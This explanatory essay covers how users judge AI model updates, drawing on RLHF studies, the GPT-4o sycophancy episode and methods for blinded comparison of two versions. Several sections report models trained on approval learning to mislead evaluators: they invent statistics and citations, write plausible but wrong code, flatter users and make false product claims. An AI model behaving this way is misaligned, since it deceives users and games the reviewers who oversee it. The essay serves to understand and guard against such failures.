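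| Completeness | Instruments show the main variables all the time | She sees results only for outputs she opens, tests or uses |
| Objectivity | A temperature or a flow rate | Often her own opinion of the answer |
| Repetition | Similar faults recur on the same equipment | Tasks vary, and each update can change which errors occur |
| Rejected outputs | The plant keeps running after she rejects a diagnosis, so she usually learns whether the fault was real | She usually deletes a rejected answer and never learns whether it was right |

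There are exceptions on both sides. A programmer whose agent must pass a good set of existing tests gets faster and more complete feedback than many pilots do. A pilot who shuts down an engine after a fire warning can't see what would have happened if she had left it running.

Opinions are also much noisier than thermometer readings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content had received ratings across the whole scale. Some of that spread must come from differences in taste, but the paper also suggests that people may rate routine answers, such as greetings, without having any real preference between them.

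The last row of the table applies to whole versions as well as single answers. If a user keeps a bad version (a false acceptance), she will eventually run into at least some of its faults. If she turns down an improvement and goes back to the old version (a miss), she will hardly ever learn of the mistake from experience.

### When experience teaches well

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it. In a kind learning environment the two match closely, so what people learn in the first holds in the second. People in a wicked environment can learn diligently and still be wrong, because the settings don't match. Brooker (2019), an engineer, uses this distinction in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* to argue that engineers should build kind systems.

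An update can suddenly turn a kind learning environment into a wicked one, because the user learned where the old version fails and now has to work with the new one. The grid game had a different mismatch. People who saw only the board they had corrected had to choose a policy for 18 boards.

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) cites an extreme example from Hogarth, in which an early twentieth-century physician had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which made him more confident in a worthless skill.

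Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition and Klein had spent his studying its successes. They expected to disagree, but agreed that skilled intuition has two requirements. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under such conditions.

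The two conditions help explain why some professions develop expertise and others do not. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau (1992), who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Shanteau also thought that expertise develops more easily when what people judge stays the same. By that reasoning, it would be harder to become expert at judging software that changes every month. Auditors appeared on both his lists. They may do well with hard data such as accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud.

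A user's skill with an AI agent probably divides in a similar way. She may judge hundreds of its outputs a month and soon learn whether many of them were right. If the agent is updated monthly, she judges only 12 updates a year and seldom learns whether she judged them correctly. She could become very good at spotting a bad spreadsheet formula without getting any better at spotting a bad update. The developers in METR's study similarly had years of practice at their tasks but no feedback on how much time AI was saving them.

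A user can't tell how good her evidence is from how confident she feels. Kahneman and Klein write that confidence often depends on the consistency of the available information, not its quality, so evidence that is both redundant and flimsy makes people overconfident. A user who watches her new agent open three files before editing them has this kind of evidence.

### Checking only what looks wrong

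Most users check the outputs that seem suspicious and accept the rest. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it measures accuracy poorly. Suppose an agent files 100 invoices under different accounts and gets 80 right. Of the 20 errors, 12 look odd to the user, and so do 4 of the correct entries. She checks those 16 against the original invoices and fixes the 12 errors. She has found nothing wrong with the remaining 88 entries, so she concludes that the agent is 88% accurate.

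Then an update arrives. The new version makes more errors, but they look more plausible.

| Per 100 invoices | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Filed correctly | 80 | 75 |
| Wrong, and looks wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong, but looks right | 8 | 17 |
| Correct, but looks wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Entries she checks | 16 | 11 |
| Accuracy she infers | 88% | 92% |

(The entries in the fourth row are among those filed correctly.) Accuracy has fallen by 5 points, but to her it seems to have risen by 4. She also spends less time checking, which feels like another benefit, but twice as many errors now reach her accounts.

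The previous section gave a formula for the error rate a user sees, based on the share $r$ of errors that she recognises. Checking the suspicious entries removes her false alarms, so she sees an error rate of $re$, where $e$ is the real error rate. The new version seems better to her whenever

$$r_{\text{new}}\,e_{\text{new}} < r_{\text{old}}\,e_{\text{old}}$$

Here that is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, compared with 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The earlier calculations assumed that a user's $r$ stays the same from one version to the next. If an update can change $r$, more data no longer helps. After 10,000 invoices she would still infer 88% and 92%, only with more certainty.

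If she judged the agent only by the entries she checked, she would underrate it instead. Only 4 of the 16 entries she checked in the old version were correct, so she would put its accuracy at 25%. Something similar may have happened to the people who corrected face boxes and came to underrate the detector.

### A system trained on its judges' approval

In the simulated plants, a pump had the same fault whether or not the operator noticed it, but what people notice and like can change a language model, because developers often train models on that feedback. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, mostly straight after reading them and without finding out whether the answers are right. Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their ratings and uses its scores to fine-tune the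 language model.

The ratings contain people's mistakes as well as their good judgement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that predicts ratings accurately will therefore reward those qualities.

If a share $a$ of answers is correct, and people approve a share $h$ of correct answers and $w$ of wrong ones, then

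$$\text{approval} = a\,h + (1-a)\,w$$

If half of a model's answers are correct ($a = 0.5$), and people approve 80% of the correct answers ($h = 0.8$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($w = 0.4$), they approve 60% of answers overall. Training could raise this to 70% by making 75% of answers correct. It could also do so without making more answers correct, by making wrong answers convincing enough that people approve 60% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, but the second is likely to be easier on a task the model can't yet do.

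Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on a substitute measure while doing worse on the real objective. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) presents invented references as an unusually clear case. Telling them from real ones requires looking them up, a laborious step that preference collection usually skips. Reward hacking is not inevitable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which preference data tilt the reward towards sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and so shift the model's behaviour.

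A thumbs-up is corrective feedback, but developers who compare versions by counting thumbs-ups treat it as outcome feedback, although nobody has checked the outcome.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model trained this way misleads people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

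For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest available tests. This resembled what the students did, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
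|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns give evaluators' false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of all outputs before training and 58.5% after, which is more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

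The evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not stopped trying. But the trained models' errors were harder to catch. One model invented statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The programs also became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have accepted all three updates as clear improvements.

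Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could not tell whether an answer was correct.

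Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that received the full passages and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up beyond the missing text.

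In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers said that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies. They had withheld the passages from the reward model that judged arguments because people rarely have time to read a long source before rating an answer. That is a fair description of many users, but it doesn't support the 2024 paper's claim that its training was standard practice.

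The critics did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two kinds of training. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The evaluators' errors are still real measurements of how people judged those models, and they show that an update can make people worse at judging outputs when the model has little chance of being right. But they are a poor guide to how often this happens, particularly with today's far more capable models.

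### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, locate the problem in prediction. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In simplified form, if $U(s)$ is how well the user fares when the facts are $s$,

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\bigl(U(s)\bigr), \qquad \text{real benefit} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\bigl(U(s)\bigr)$$

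Here $b$ is what she believes about the facts after reading the advice, and $P$ is what the facts actually are. A model can raise the rating she gives by making $b$ more optimistic, without improving her choices.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots using another language model as the customer. When that model rated the service immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real benefit fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did.

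The researchers then gave 200 people a shopping task with one of two chatbots. One had learned from immediate ratings, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
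|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots on satisfaction at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference. Immediate ratings of the first chatbot did not correlate significantly with how much it had helped. The shop was artificial, and participants chose from a short menu of questions, so real shoppers might have caught more of the false claims. They might also have taken weeks to discover the rest.

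*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In the paper's marketplace test, RLHF also substantially increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's accounts of its sycophantic update, the new reward from users' ratings was one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

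None of the evaluations for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test could hardly make up for this, because if ratings favour agreeable answers, a model trained partly on ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them. The company's two favourable results could both reflect the same weakness.

After spending time talking to the model, some expert testers on staff warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that the testers were told to focus on tone and style. In its fuller account, OpenAI says only that some of them were more concerned about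 a change in tone and style.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

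User feedback therefore both contributed to the fault and helped to expose it. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and a flattering answer may be pleasant to read. People can notice the pattern over many answers, or when they compare notes and find that the model praises everyone. OpenAI's release notes also described so few of the changes that users had little reason to expect a different personality. This case can't show how often such updates go unnoticed, because only a conspicuous fault causes a public outcry within days.

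### Whether people prefer flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that sided with either them or the readers. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic responses also made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

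Many people still prefer a sycophantic model when they can try the alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice had given the most useful advice. Many of them therefore seem to have known what they were choosing, and for someone who wants to feel understood, the sycophantic model could be the better one.

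More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. Three were instructed to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, or to agree with users even against the facts, and the fourth got no extra instructions. They measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions.

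| Instructions | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Be gently supportive | 44.7% |
| Agree even against the facts | 8.7% |

People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the model with no extra instructions, which already agreed with users much of the time.

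Suppose a developer replaced the accuracy-first version with the one that had no extra instructions and judged the update by these ratings. The update would look like an improvement, because average satisfaction would rise from 3.76 to 4.41 out of 5 and trust from 3.73 to 4.26. But accuracy under pressure would fall by 22 points, so the model would be worse for users who wanted correct answers.

One weakness of the comparison is that the policy discussions had no right answers and the accuracy test used different questions. People may also have approved less of the accuracy-first version because of its manner rather than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the models' help. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, so the extra accuracy may not have helped much on an easy task.

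Very strong flattery can backfire. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants saw responses ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic, and could tell that the flattery was increasing. They generally found responses warmest when these were supportive but balanced, and in most cases less warm when the flattery became excessive. Users are therefore more likely to reject an update that makes a model fawn than one that makes it slightly too agreeable, so the slightly too agreeable update is more likely to pass an A/B test and stay in use.

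### What carries over from process control

Older research, such as the 1993 flight simulation, predicts that people will catch a machine's errors if monitoring it is their only task. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a single task and money at stake, yet they accepted far more wrong outputs after the model's training. Time limits made their job harder, but the limits were the same before and after. Freeing a user from other work will not help much if she can't recognise the remaining errors.

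The prediction that trust follows performance after a short delay also fails here. The trust equation includes a term for faults, but it holds only if the operator can see them. Training on approval can remove the visible faults and leave the hidden ones. In the simulated shop, satisfaction rose as the benefit fell, and the gap grew as training continued.

A third assumption is that a routine for checking stays useful. Operators of the space capsule could learn which readings would expose a wrong diagnosis, and those readings kept working. But an evaluator who always looks for the same few mistakes helps train a model to avoid those mistakes in particular. Using her routine therefore makes it less useful, much as the physician's examinations changed which patients fell ill.

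People's reactions to a failure they can see have changed much less. Ratings of the first shopping chatbot fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought, as experiments on pumps and diagnostic aids suggest they would. The link between success and checking probably holds too, so a user who finds fewer suspicious entries after an update will check fewer, whether the agent has become more accurate or only more plausible. People's immediate ratings correlated with how much a chatbot had helped them when it had learned from outcomes, but were useless when it had learned to produce good impressions.

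## What brings trust into line with the update's real effect

A drop in false acceptance does not prove that a remedy works, because a user who rejects every update never accepts a bad one. The user may have become better at telling good updates from bad ones, or only less willing to accept any update. Ana, in the earlier example, judged 100 updates with a sensitivity of 0.76 and accepted 28 of the 40 that had not helped. Either of two changes would reduce those 28 false acceptances. A stern warning could move her criterion to zero, or she could get four times as much evidence of the same quality, which would double her sensitivity, and use the criterion that is best when 60% of updates help.

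| | Good updates accepted, of 60 | Bad updates accepted, of 40 | Correct judgements, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54 | 28 | 66 |
| After the warning | 39 | 14 | 65 |
| With four times the evidence | 51 | 12 | 79 |

With the warning, she accepts half as many bad updates, but she also accepts 15 fewer good ones. Many experiments on automation report only how often people follow wrong advice, and that figure falls in both cases.

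### Replacing the expectation

The simplest way to stop the word "new" from influencing a judgement is to hide it. A colleague or a short script can randomly assign the letters A and B to the two versions' outputs for each task. In the experiment with identical mice and chatbots, the "new" label alone produced a strong preference, so hiding it should remove that preference without making the user suspicious of updates in general. If she has good reason to think that most updates help, she can take that into account after scoring the outputs, which avoids counting it twice.

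A regular user may still recognise the old version by its habits when the label is hidden, as many GPT-4o users probably could. Hiding the label also doesn't help users spot outputs that are convincing but wrong. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, but they still approved a larger share of the wrong answers produced after training.

A developer can also give the user a measurement to replace her expectation. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how stating a model's accuracy affects people's trust in it. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 speed-dating events would want to see their date again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy,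 while others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large data set. These statements were true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy on 500 test cases but made the same predictions on these 40. Halfway through, each person saw their own score and the model's score, which was always 80%.

Before that screen, the stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment with 757 people, the screen showed a score of either 55% or 100%. After a score of 100%, people still followed a model more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%, but after a score of 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a significant difference. In a third experiment with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy had an effect even after a score of 55%, but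 the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

People weighed the two figures fairly sensibly. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 16 or lower on 20 tasks about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% gives little reason to doubt the claim. The same model will score 11 or lower only about 0.01% of the time, so a score of 55% is a very good reason to doubt it.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, stating a model's accuracy changed how readily people accepted identical advice, but did not help them tell which predictions were wrong. A useful statement about an update gives the accuracy of both versions on the same tasks. The user can then see whether the new version is more accurate, provided the tasks resemble hers. An agent that has improved on a public test may have become worse at working with her spreadsheets. Yin and colleagues stated the accuracy of only one model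 at a time, so their experiments do not show how well people use a comparison between two versions.

### Choosing what to show

Giving both versions the same tasks roughly halves the number of runs a user needs. If the agent edits files, each version needs a fresh copy of them, or the second will start from the first one's work. The two versions will probably do much the same thing in most runs, so a user with little time would rather see the cases where they differ.

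HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, picks out important moments from one agent's behaviour. It uses the agent's Q-values, which are its own estimates of the total reward it will get after taking each possible action. In a later form of the method, the importance of a situation $s$ is the gap between the best action and the second best:

$$\text{importance}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \text{second-highest}_a\, Q(s,a)$$

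A large gap means the agent estimates that a mistake at that moment would be serious. However, two competent agents are likely to rate the same moments as important and act the same way in them, so their summaries can look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a method that looks for the differences themselves:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays. In every situation, the software asks the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would have done.
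2. When the two choose different actions, the Disagreer goes its own way for a few steps (five in a video game, ten in a driving simulation). The software records the result and returns the Disagreer to the point where they parted.
3. After ten runs the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.
4. The software ranks the disagreements by how far apart the two agents ended up. It shows the top five as clips, leaving out those that largely repeat one another.

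For the ranking, the software rescales each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' estimates of a situation to get its value $V$. If the Leader ends up in $s_L$ and the Disagreer in $s_D$, then

$$\text{importance} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Suppose the two agents rate the Leader's final situation 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is |1.7 − 0.7| = 1.0. But if each agent rates its own final situation 0.9 and the other's 0.3, both sums are 1.2 and the importance is zero. The rule therefore tends to leave out cases where the agents' ratings favour different outcomes. An update trained on a misspecified reward could produce many such cases, and the user would want to see them.

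In the first of two experiments, 74 people chose the better player from each of three pairs of agents in Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. In the pair most like an ordinary update, the agents had the same rewards, but one had trained for 1,000 games and the other for 2,000. The second scored more than twice as much. People who watched disagreement clips chose the better agent significantly more often in all three pairs than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because in one clip its frog hopped back and forth between logs. The HIGHLIGHTS group was no less confident than the other group, so its members could not have told from their own confidence that the clips were misleading.

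Since participants had to choose one agent from each pair, this looks like a real gain in sensitivity. It may come partly from the display, though, because the disagreement clips showed both agents together and the HIGHLIGHTS videos showed them separately. In the second experiment, 45 people compared driving agents trained with different goals. Disagreement clips gave a significant advantage for only one of two pairs. In the other pair, an agent rewarded for keeping its distance happened to appear on an empty stretch of lane, where it drove fast and looked careless.

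The five largest differences can misrepresent the average, as a contrast board can in the grid game. The table describes two invented updates, each of which changes the results of 100 in every 1,000 tasks.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Improved tasks | 20, saving 10 minutes each | 95, saving 2 minutes each |
| Worsened tasks | 80, costing 4 minutes each | 5, costing 60 minutes each |
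| Net effect per 1,000 tasks | 120 minutes lost | 110 minutes lost |
| The five largest differences | Five improvements | Five regressions |
| Five changed tasks drawn at random | On average, one improvement and four regressions | 77% chance of five improvements |

Updates A and B both do harm, but clips of the largest differences hide the harm A does, and a random selection usually misses the harm B does. Clips chosen for contrast are good for finding rare disasters, but only a count or a random sample can show how the gains and losses balance. A display should give the totals next to the clips.

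To find the contrast boards that helped people reject bad updates, the software that Solomon and colleagues used needed both versions' scores on every candidate board. It could have averaged those scores and shown people which version was better. Contrast displays are more useful when nobody can score the results automatically, but then the software must find the contrasts another way, such as by comparing actions. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing the corrected case as well as the contrasting one, so that users see both what their feedback changed and what else happened.

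### Listing what changed

A clip shows one difference but not how common it is. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, propose giving users a searchable list of the kinds of case on which a new version does better or worse. They start with two measures. Let $D$ be 1 for a case the update fixes, −1 for a regression and 0 for a case it leaves as right or wrong as before. Then

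$$\mu = \mathbb{E}(D), \qquad \sigma^2 = \Pr(D \neq 0) - \mu^2$$

$\mu$ is the average improvement, and $\sigma$ measures how uneven it is. An update that fixes 5% of cases and breaks none has a $\mu$ of 0.05 and a $\sigma$ of 0.22. One that fixes 10% and breaks 5% has the same $\mu$ but a $\sigma$ of 0.38, so its users have more reason to ask which cases broke.

Software first converts each image or question into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar numbers. It then groups similar cases on which the two versions performed in a similar way, and proposes a description of each group, such as "black and white photos". A person corrects the description and labels a small sample to check that it fits. Users can then search the groups on a web page for the kinds of case they care about.

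Eyuboglu and colleagues applied this to updates of three image-tagging services and three language models. OpenAI's language model improved on 21.2% of questions and got worse on 14%. Google's image tagger became more accurate overall, but its accuracy at tagging people fell by 17.7 points in black and white photos and by 40.9 points in pictures of baseball. A newspaper that used it to search an archive could reasonably have rejected the update. The researchers found 63 significant declines in particular groups of images. They describe these as cases where performance improved overall, but that description doesn't fit any that came from EveryPixel, whose service became slightly less accurate on average.

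A list like this helps users judge whether an update is good or bad for their own work, and it can show gains as well as losses. But the lists were far from complete, since the groups accounted for only 16.7% of the variation in $D$ for EveryPixel, 12.4% for Google and 5.3% for Microsoft. A user who finds no warning about her kind of work therefore cannot conclude that the update is safe for it. Testing many groups also produces false positives. Among 100 groups that have not really changed, about five will look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each group.

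Users also have to read the change list. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a software update that Tesla issued in December 2023, as part of a recall of two million cars, to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself. The update came with an optional summary of the changes but no training, and videos show that its instructions were easy to ignore. A change list's warning about black and white photos is more likely to help if it appears when a user uploads one.

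### Getting people to check

Better evidence does little for users who never look at it, and one remedy is to let them see the system fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using the simulated space capsule and 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. All the students heard that the diagnostic aid could fail. It worked perfectly throughout training for half of them and missed two of ten faults for the others.

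| | Only told about failures | Saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The training probably increased students' sensitivity to faults the aid missed, because finding such a fault requires looking at the readings, not just distrusting the aid, and the trained students looked at them more. By the second missed fault, the other group had nearly caught up, since they had learned the same lesson from the first. Training therefore mattered most for the first failure. This benefit is considerable if that failure deletes a client's records, but small if it only misplaces a comma.

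The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) that found the opposite. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. A user who has seen an update delete files may therefore watch for deletions and overlook wrong figures. Training for updates should include several kinds of regression, although a new version can still fail in a way that users have not trained for.

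Trust can carry over more easily than caution. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system kept that level of trust in other systems, including some that may have been less capable. Similarly, a good earlier version of an AI system could make users trust a poor update too much.

Explaining the errors takes less effort than staging them. Skitka tested explanations, reminders and teamwork with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The experiment used the same flight simulation as before, in which the aid made six wrong recommendations and failed to announce six events. Some students were told that they *could* verify the aid's recommendations and others that they *must*. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors were and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

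| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with both errors explained | 2.59 |

The explanation significantly reduced commission errors, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. The reduction partly qualifies the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Neither the order to verify nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka reports no separate figures for how the explanation affected responses to correct recommendations, so students who received it may have followed fewer recommendations of any kind.

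Adding a second person did not help either. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A colleague who reviews an update between other jobs might help just as little. The experiment does not show whether a second person with no other task would help.

People who are accountable expect to have to justify their decisions, which gives them a reason to check. The evidence that accountability helps is mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who had not been made accountable. In Mosier and colleagues' study of professional pilots, imposing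 accountability had no significant effect. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for. A manager accountable for releasing an update on time has a reason to find it acceptable, whereas one accountable for the accuracy of the comparison has a reason to look for regressions.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Interfaces can also make checking harder to skip. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three forcing designs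 did not differ significantly, so the results below combine them.

| Identifying the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person was correct | 8% | 27% |
| AI right: person was correct | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions: person was correct | 56% | 57% |

Buçinca and colleagues report the other rows directly, and the third can be calculated from them because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing people to think helped when the AI was wrong but seems to have reduced correct answers when it was right, so overall performance hardly changed. With these figures, the gain exceeds the loss only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This threshold is rough because small errors in the percentages would change it considerably.

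If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and $c$ moved from about −0.5 to −0.2. This calculation is also approximate, because some people would have worked out the right ingredient themselves. People became better at telling right advice from wrong, and more sceptical of advice overall. In cases where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI, who identified the right ingredient 49% of the time.

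The designs that reduced overreliance most got the least favourable ratings, and they helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, reduce performance or lower trust. Few people would accept a 30-second wait before every answer from an assistant they use all day, but an update needs only one comparison, so the extra effort is easier to justify.

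Someone comparing two versions could work out the right result for each test task before looking at either output. She is then less likely to accept a plausible error as correct. She could also write down beforehand which results would persuade her to keep the new version, so that she doesn't lower her standard after seeing them.

### A procedure for comparing two versions

Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know whether a new version of its agent prepares tax returns better than the old one. It could proceed as follows:

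1. **Set the rule.** A partner who answers for accuracy, not for the launch date, writes down what counts as a correct return. She decides that the firm will switch only if the 95% confidence interval for the improvement lies above zero.
2. **Draw the cases.** The firm takes 400 past returns at random, including ones that nobody checked. It leaves out returns whose corrections helped to train the new version. Rare but expensive kinds of return go into a separate test, so that they do not distort the average.
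3. **Run both versions.** Each version gets the same instructions and a fresh copy of the same files.
4. **Hide the versions.** A script marks the outputs A and B, in a new random order for each return. For every return on which they differ, a reviewer works out the disputed entries from the original documents before seeing either output. She can skip identical outputs, because they cannot change the difference between the versions.
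5. **Count the results and list the regressions.** Only then does the firm find out which output came from which version.

Suppose the results are these:

| Result | Returns |
|---|---|
| Identical outputs | 300 |
| Different outputs, both correct | 24 |
| Different outputs, both wrong | 16 |
| Only the new version correct | 36 |
| Only the old version correct (regressions) | 24 |

The new version is correct on 12 more returns, an improvement of 3 percentage points. With $b$ fixes and $r$ regressions among $n$ returns, the standard error of the improvement is

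$$\frac{\sqrt{b+r-(b-r)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{60-144/400}}{400} \approx 0.019$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +6.8 points. By its own rule, the firm should not switch yet.

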